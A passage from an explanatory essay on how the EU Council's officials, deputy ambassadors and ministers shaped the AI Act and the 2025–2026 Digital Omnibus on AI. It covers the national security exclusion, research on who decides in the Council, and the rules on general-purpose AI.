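Malgieri and Tiani objected that a biometric recognition system developed only for national security would escape even the Act's limited restrictions on live facial recognition. Its developers might leave out safeguards, and the system could then make more errors. Recital -12a partly addresses this by requiring compliance when the system moves to police work, but by then it has already been designed. The recital also does not protect people whom a security service misidentifies. Malgieri and Tiani were writing about Slovenia's draft, which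 still contained "exclusively", so their objection is stronger against the final text. The treaty is a strong argument for letting governments keep control of their security services, but a weaker one for leaving the boundary of the exclusion so vague.

The 2024 Act restores "exclusively" for systems with military, defence or national security purposes, while keeping the exclusion for both public and private bodies.

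## What officials settled and what ambassadors and ministers decided

Officials had settled the wording of the whole AI Act, including all four disputed points, before Coreper took up the final text on 18 November 2022. The deputy ambassadors and then the ministers approved it without changes. How much this reveals about who was in charge depends on what each level can do in practice and how closely governments steered their officials from home.

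### The three levels side by side

| | Working party | Coreper I | TTE Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Attachés and ministry experts | Deputy ambassadors | Ministers |
| What they discuss | The whole text, article by article | Points that officials left open, and mandates for trilogues | General direction, remaining political disputes, the formal decision |
| Room to depart from instructions | Little, though they can ask their capital for new ones | Somewhat more, because they can press the capital and weigh one file against another | The most, within limits that their cabinet or parliament sets |
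| Can the public watch? | No | No | Yes for draft laws, but not at informal meetings |

Officials did more than technical work on the AI Act. They also drafted the answer to whether intelligence services have to follow it. This does not fit well with the usual short account of the EU Council, which a speaker gave in a briefing to the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association of corporate lobbyists. The speaker said that working parties agree on "more technical aspects" of a draft law and ministers adopt decisions.

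Officials' room to negotiate also varies from person to person. *Council working groups* (Olsen, 2011), a doctoral thesis, drew partly on interviews with 36 members of eight groups. The interviewees generally thought that attachés, who deal with EU colleagues all the time, were often more willing to compromise than experts who travel in from a ministry.

Coreper also has some say over whether ministers' discussions of matters other than draft laws are public. On 16 November 2022, two days before it dealt with the AI Act, the committee agreed to hold the ministers' coming debate on digital skills in public, according to the Council of the EU's summary record.

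### The AI Act above the working party, 2021–2022

Telecom ministers gave their first guidance on the AI Act on 14 or 15 October 2021, at an informal half-day meeting that Slovenia devoted entirely to the Act. The Council of the EU later reported in a note to ministers that they had confirmed their support for a "horizontal and human-centric approach". Horizontal here means one law for all sectors. Czechia still had doubts about this that autumn, but no presidency afterwards tried to split the Act by sector. The ministers were endorsing what the Commission had already proposed. Their guidance did not cover how officials should define AI or which systems they should treat as high-risk.

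Ministers reviewed progress twice more, in December 2021 and June 2022. Both times they had the presidencies' progress reports but no complete compromise text. Slovenia's partial redraft was only days old at the December meeting, and France finished its consolidated version in mid-June, after the ministers had met.

At Coreper's meeting on 18 November 2022, the AI Act came after 16 other items on the agenda, which ranged from joint gas purchases to sports facilities. The summary record gives the outcome in one sentence: the committee "prepared this item for the Council meeting". The same wording appears under most of the other items, so it does not show how long the committee discussed the Act. A note to ministers a week later reported that Coreper had agreed unanimously to send the text to the Council "without any changes".

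On 6 December, ministers adopted the Czech presidency's text of 11 November as the Council's general approach, without further changes.

Despite the unanimity, Germany had a statement entered in Coreper's record, and the secretariat attached it to the ministers' papers as the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022). Germany supported the text but saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects". (The German original, *noch Verbesserungspotential*, is milder and closer to "still room for improvement".) It trusted that negotiators would give these aspects "serious and careful consideration" in the talks with the Parliament.

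The statement does not name the aspects but refers to Germany's written comments of 8 November, the date of the working party's last meeting on the Act. Germany was absent from both of the secretariat's big tables of national comments, so this reference is useful evidence that it did comment in writing, at least at the end. The statement also shows how little citizens could learn from the ministerial stage, since a German voter could read that the government wanted improvements but not which ones. On the same day, Denmark gave more detail about its position on a separate regulation on digital identity. It supported the text "in the spirit of compromise" but strongly regretted a specific requirement for digital wallets.

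By making the statement, Germany let the presidency have its unanimous result and could still raise its objections in the trilogues, where the text would be open to change again.

### Research on who decides

For years, textbooks gave ministers a very small part in Council decisions, based on figures from a 1997 book by Fiona Hayes-Renshaw and Helen Wallace, who had warned that the figures rested on "hearsay evidence". In *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?*, Häge (2008) replaced them with a count of 180 binding acts from 2003, using agendas and Council documents to trace each act through the hierarchy. He credited the working party if an act went through Coreper without discussion, Coreper if it was the last to discuss the act, and the ministers if they were.

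Häge also recorded the highest level that ever discussed each act. Olsen did something similar for 259 directives and regulations from 2005 to 2009, with usable data on 250.

| | Working party | Coreper or another senior committee | Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner's estimate, published 1997 | 70% | 15–20% | 10–15% |
| Häge, last level to discuss the act | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Häge, highest level to discuss it | 31% | 21% | 48% |
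| Olsen, highest level to discuss it | 33% | 13% | 54% |

Ministers looked still more important in transport, telecoms and energy. They took the last decision on 14 of the 21 acts in Häge's sample and had discussed all 21. Olsen found that working groups in this field finished only 5 of 48 acts without discussion at a higher level. These numbers are weak evidence about WP TELECOM, however, because 44 of the acts in Olsen's sample came from the Commission's energy and transport department and only four from the department for the information society.

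A bigger difficulty in applying these counts to the AI Act is that they treat each law as a single decision. Because the Act was on the ministers' agenda for discussion on 6 December 2022, both of Häge's measures would count the general approach as the ministers' decision, even though the ministers did not change a word. Häge acknowledged that officials will have resolved most issues in a file before ministers see it, so his results exaggerate the ministers' part. He was less worried about items on which everyone has agreed beforehand, reasoning that a minister who makes even a symbolic statement must know what is in the text. That seems doubtful for a law of 85 articles plus annexes.

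Officials' share is much higher when estimated by content. Olsen's interviewees thought that working groups settle up to 70 to 99 per cent of a law's content. Ondřej Doležel gave the same range in nearly the same words in a 2024 article on the Council during the Covid-19 pandemic, so he may have been repeating Olsen's figure. Olsen's interviewees also belonged to the groups whose importance they were judging, and nobody has a good way to measure content, since changing one word in the national security exclusion can matter more than ten pages on documentation.

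Häge's count from 2008 found that working parties made 43 per cent of Council decisions, the largest share. This does not quite support his 2016 statement that they make the majority in practice, because the share becomes a majority only if Coreper's decisions are added.

Some practitioners defend the system by saying that officials keep to technical details and leave sensitive matters to ministers. Häge cites Fouilleux, de Maillard and Smith (2005) for this view, but doubts whether anyone can sort issues into technical and political before the negotiation starts. There is some evidence for a division of labour between whole files. Häge (2007), in *Committee Decision-making in the Council of the European Union*, analysed 439 proposals and found that officials tend to decide only the less prominent and more complex ones. According to Olsen's interviewees, groups try to finish technical files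 themselves partly because Coreper can react badly to receiving them. The AI Act was both prominent and complex, which may be why it formally went to the ministers, but with its text already settled.

A stronger argument for the ministers' influence is that they can shape a text without being in the room. Officials in the working party act on instructions, and a sensible attaché does not agree to something the minister will reject a month later. If ministers approve a text unaltered, officials may already have built in what ministers wanted. Häge makes a similar point, arguing that the gap in accountability is smaller the more closely ministers shape the national position and authorise concessions.

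This is plausible for the AI Act. Slovakia's complaint about short deadlines and the Dutch caretaker government's caution are signs that officials were waiting for political backing at home. But the argument has two limits. Most instructions from the 27 capitals are not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether a minister made a decision or a minister's office passed on an official's draft. Instructions also set out only the position an attaché must defend. The presidency chooses the compromise, and the attaché must then seek new instructions on it.

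### Trilogues in 2023

The balance between officials and ambassadors shifted after the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The working party could tell the presidency what governments might accept in trilogues, but only Coreper could change the mandate.

Spain took over the presidency on 1 July and turned to the working party straight away. It planned to sound out governments on 5 July, ahead of a trilogue on the 18th, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*. The paper for the meeting resembled the one Czechia had used a year earlier, with several options for each dispute:

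- On the definition of AI, governments could move towards the Parliament's version, which followed the OECD's, keep their own, or wait for the OECD to finish its work.
- The Parliament wanted an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone put a high-risk system into use. The Council's text had no such duty. Spain suggested moving closer to the Parliament but dropping a six-week consultation that went with it.
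- For high-risk classification, one possible middle way was a set of binding rules with clear risk criteria that companies would have to apply.

The four conditions in Article 6(3) of the 2024 Act look much like that middle way, so the officials' discussion was more than a formality. But the officials were now preparing concessions, and the Council's draft was only one of the texts under negotiation. Spain went back to Coreper for changes to its mandate as the talks narrowed.

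### General-purpose AI

Ambassadors and ministers had their greatest influence on the rules for general-purpose AI, systems such as large language models that can serve many purposes. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for these systems. An early Council draft placed obligations on whoever put such a system to a high-risk use, and few on its original developer.

France replaced that approach on 13 May 2022 with a new Title IA, which the Council of the EU circulated four days before the working party was to discuss it. If a general-purpose system could be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data and technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt, and any provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions,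 as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

Czechia kept the title but removed its immediate effect. Under the final text, the requirements would apply only once the Commission, after a consultation and an impact assessment, had adopted an implementing act specifying how. In its note to ministers, Coreper was open about the appeal of this arrangement, which would let governments "keep the final say". The Council also now had a position on general-purpose AI without having decided what developers would have to do.

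OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between Coreper's approval and the ministers' meeting. The ministers adopted Title IA unchanged. Over the next year, the question that officials had put off became one of the hardest in the negotiation, because the Parliament wanted the law itself to impose binding duties on developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build.

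In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed this. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Attachés in the working party could not have negotiated away this opposition, because the three governments together represented well over a third of the EU's population and needed only one more country to block the Act.

Negotiators still reached a deal on 9 December 2023. It set duties for all providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", and kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show compliance. It dropped Title IA and its implementing act. The three governments had not got self-regulation, and Coreper took until 2 February 2024 to approve the final text, again unanimously. Ministers adopted the Act on 21 May.

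### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its high-risk rules. The bill went to the Antici Group (Simplification), a different route from that of the original law. The Antici Group consists of close aides to the ambassadors and prepares the meetings of Coreper II. Its simplification branch handles bills that trim EU rules across several fields.

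| | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Group of officials | WP TELECOM | Antici Group (Simplification) |
| First mandate for trilogues | Ministers, 6 December 2022 | Coreper, 13 March 2026 |
| Deal with the Parliament | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Coreper approves the deal | 2 February 2024 | 13 May 2026 |
| Council adopts the law | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |

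The Council took over 19 months to reach its position on the original AI Act and less than four to reach one on the amendment, the Omnibus. Cyprus, which held the presidency, sent the group a first note on 9 January and hoped for a mandate by March or April, as reported in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*. By 12 February the Council was circulating a second compromise text. The choice of group probably explains only part of the speed. The Omnibus was also far shorter than the AI Act, and the high-risk rules it was meant to delay would otherwise start to apply on 2 August 2026.

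The drafting method changed little, but more choices of substance reached Coreper. Ministers adopted no general approach, so Coreper set the mandate itself and then had to return to the substance repeatedly. It revised the mandate on 22 April, and a trilogue on 28 April failed. On 30 April, the secretariat sent Coreper a note with options labelled A to D, according to the Council of the EU. Czechia had put similar choices to attachés in July 2022.

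The main dispute concerned AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The AI Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to products under one list of laws, and leaves products under a second list mostly to their sectors' own rules. The Parliament wanted to move some or all laws from the first list to the second, and almost all governments opposed this. Option A was to offer only a package of measures against duplicate requirements. Options B and C added concessions, such as an August 2027 deadline for the Commission to settle overlaps. Option D was to move one law, the Machinery Regulation, to the second list.

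Machinery appears to have been part of the settlement, since the final law's title includes an amendment to the Machinery Regulation that the Commission's proposal did not have.

After the deal, Coreper authorised the presidency to send the Parliament a letter saying that the Council would accept the text if the Parliament adopted it unchanged, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Such a letter in effect commits the Council before ministers vote. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

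Ministers for employment, social policy and health adopted the Omnibus for the Council on 29 June 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows. Coreper II had cleared the text five days before. They could do this because any formation of ministers can adopt a text that needs no further discussion. Häge mentions that agriculture ministers can adopt asylum laws in the same way.

Some sources give a later date because the regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.
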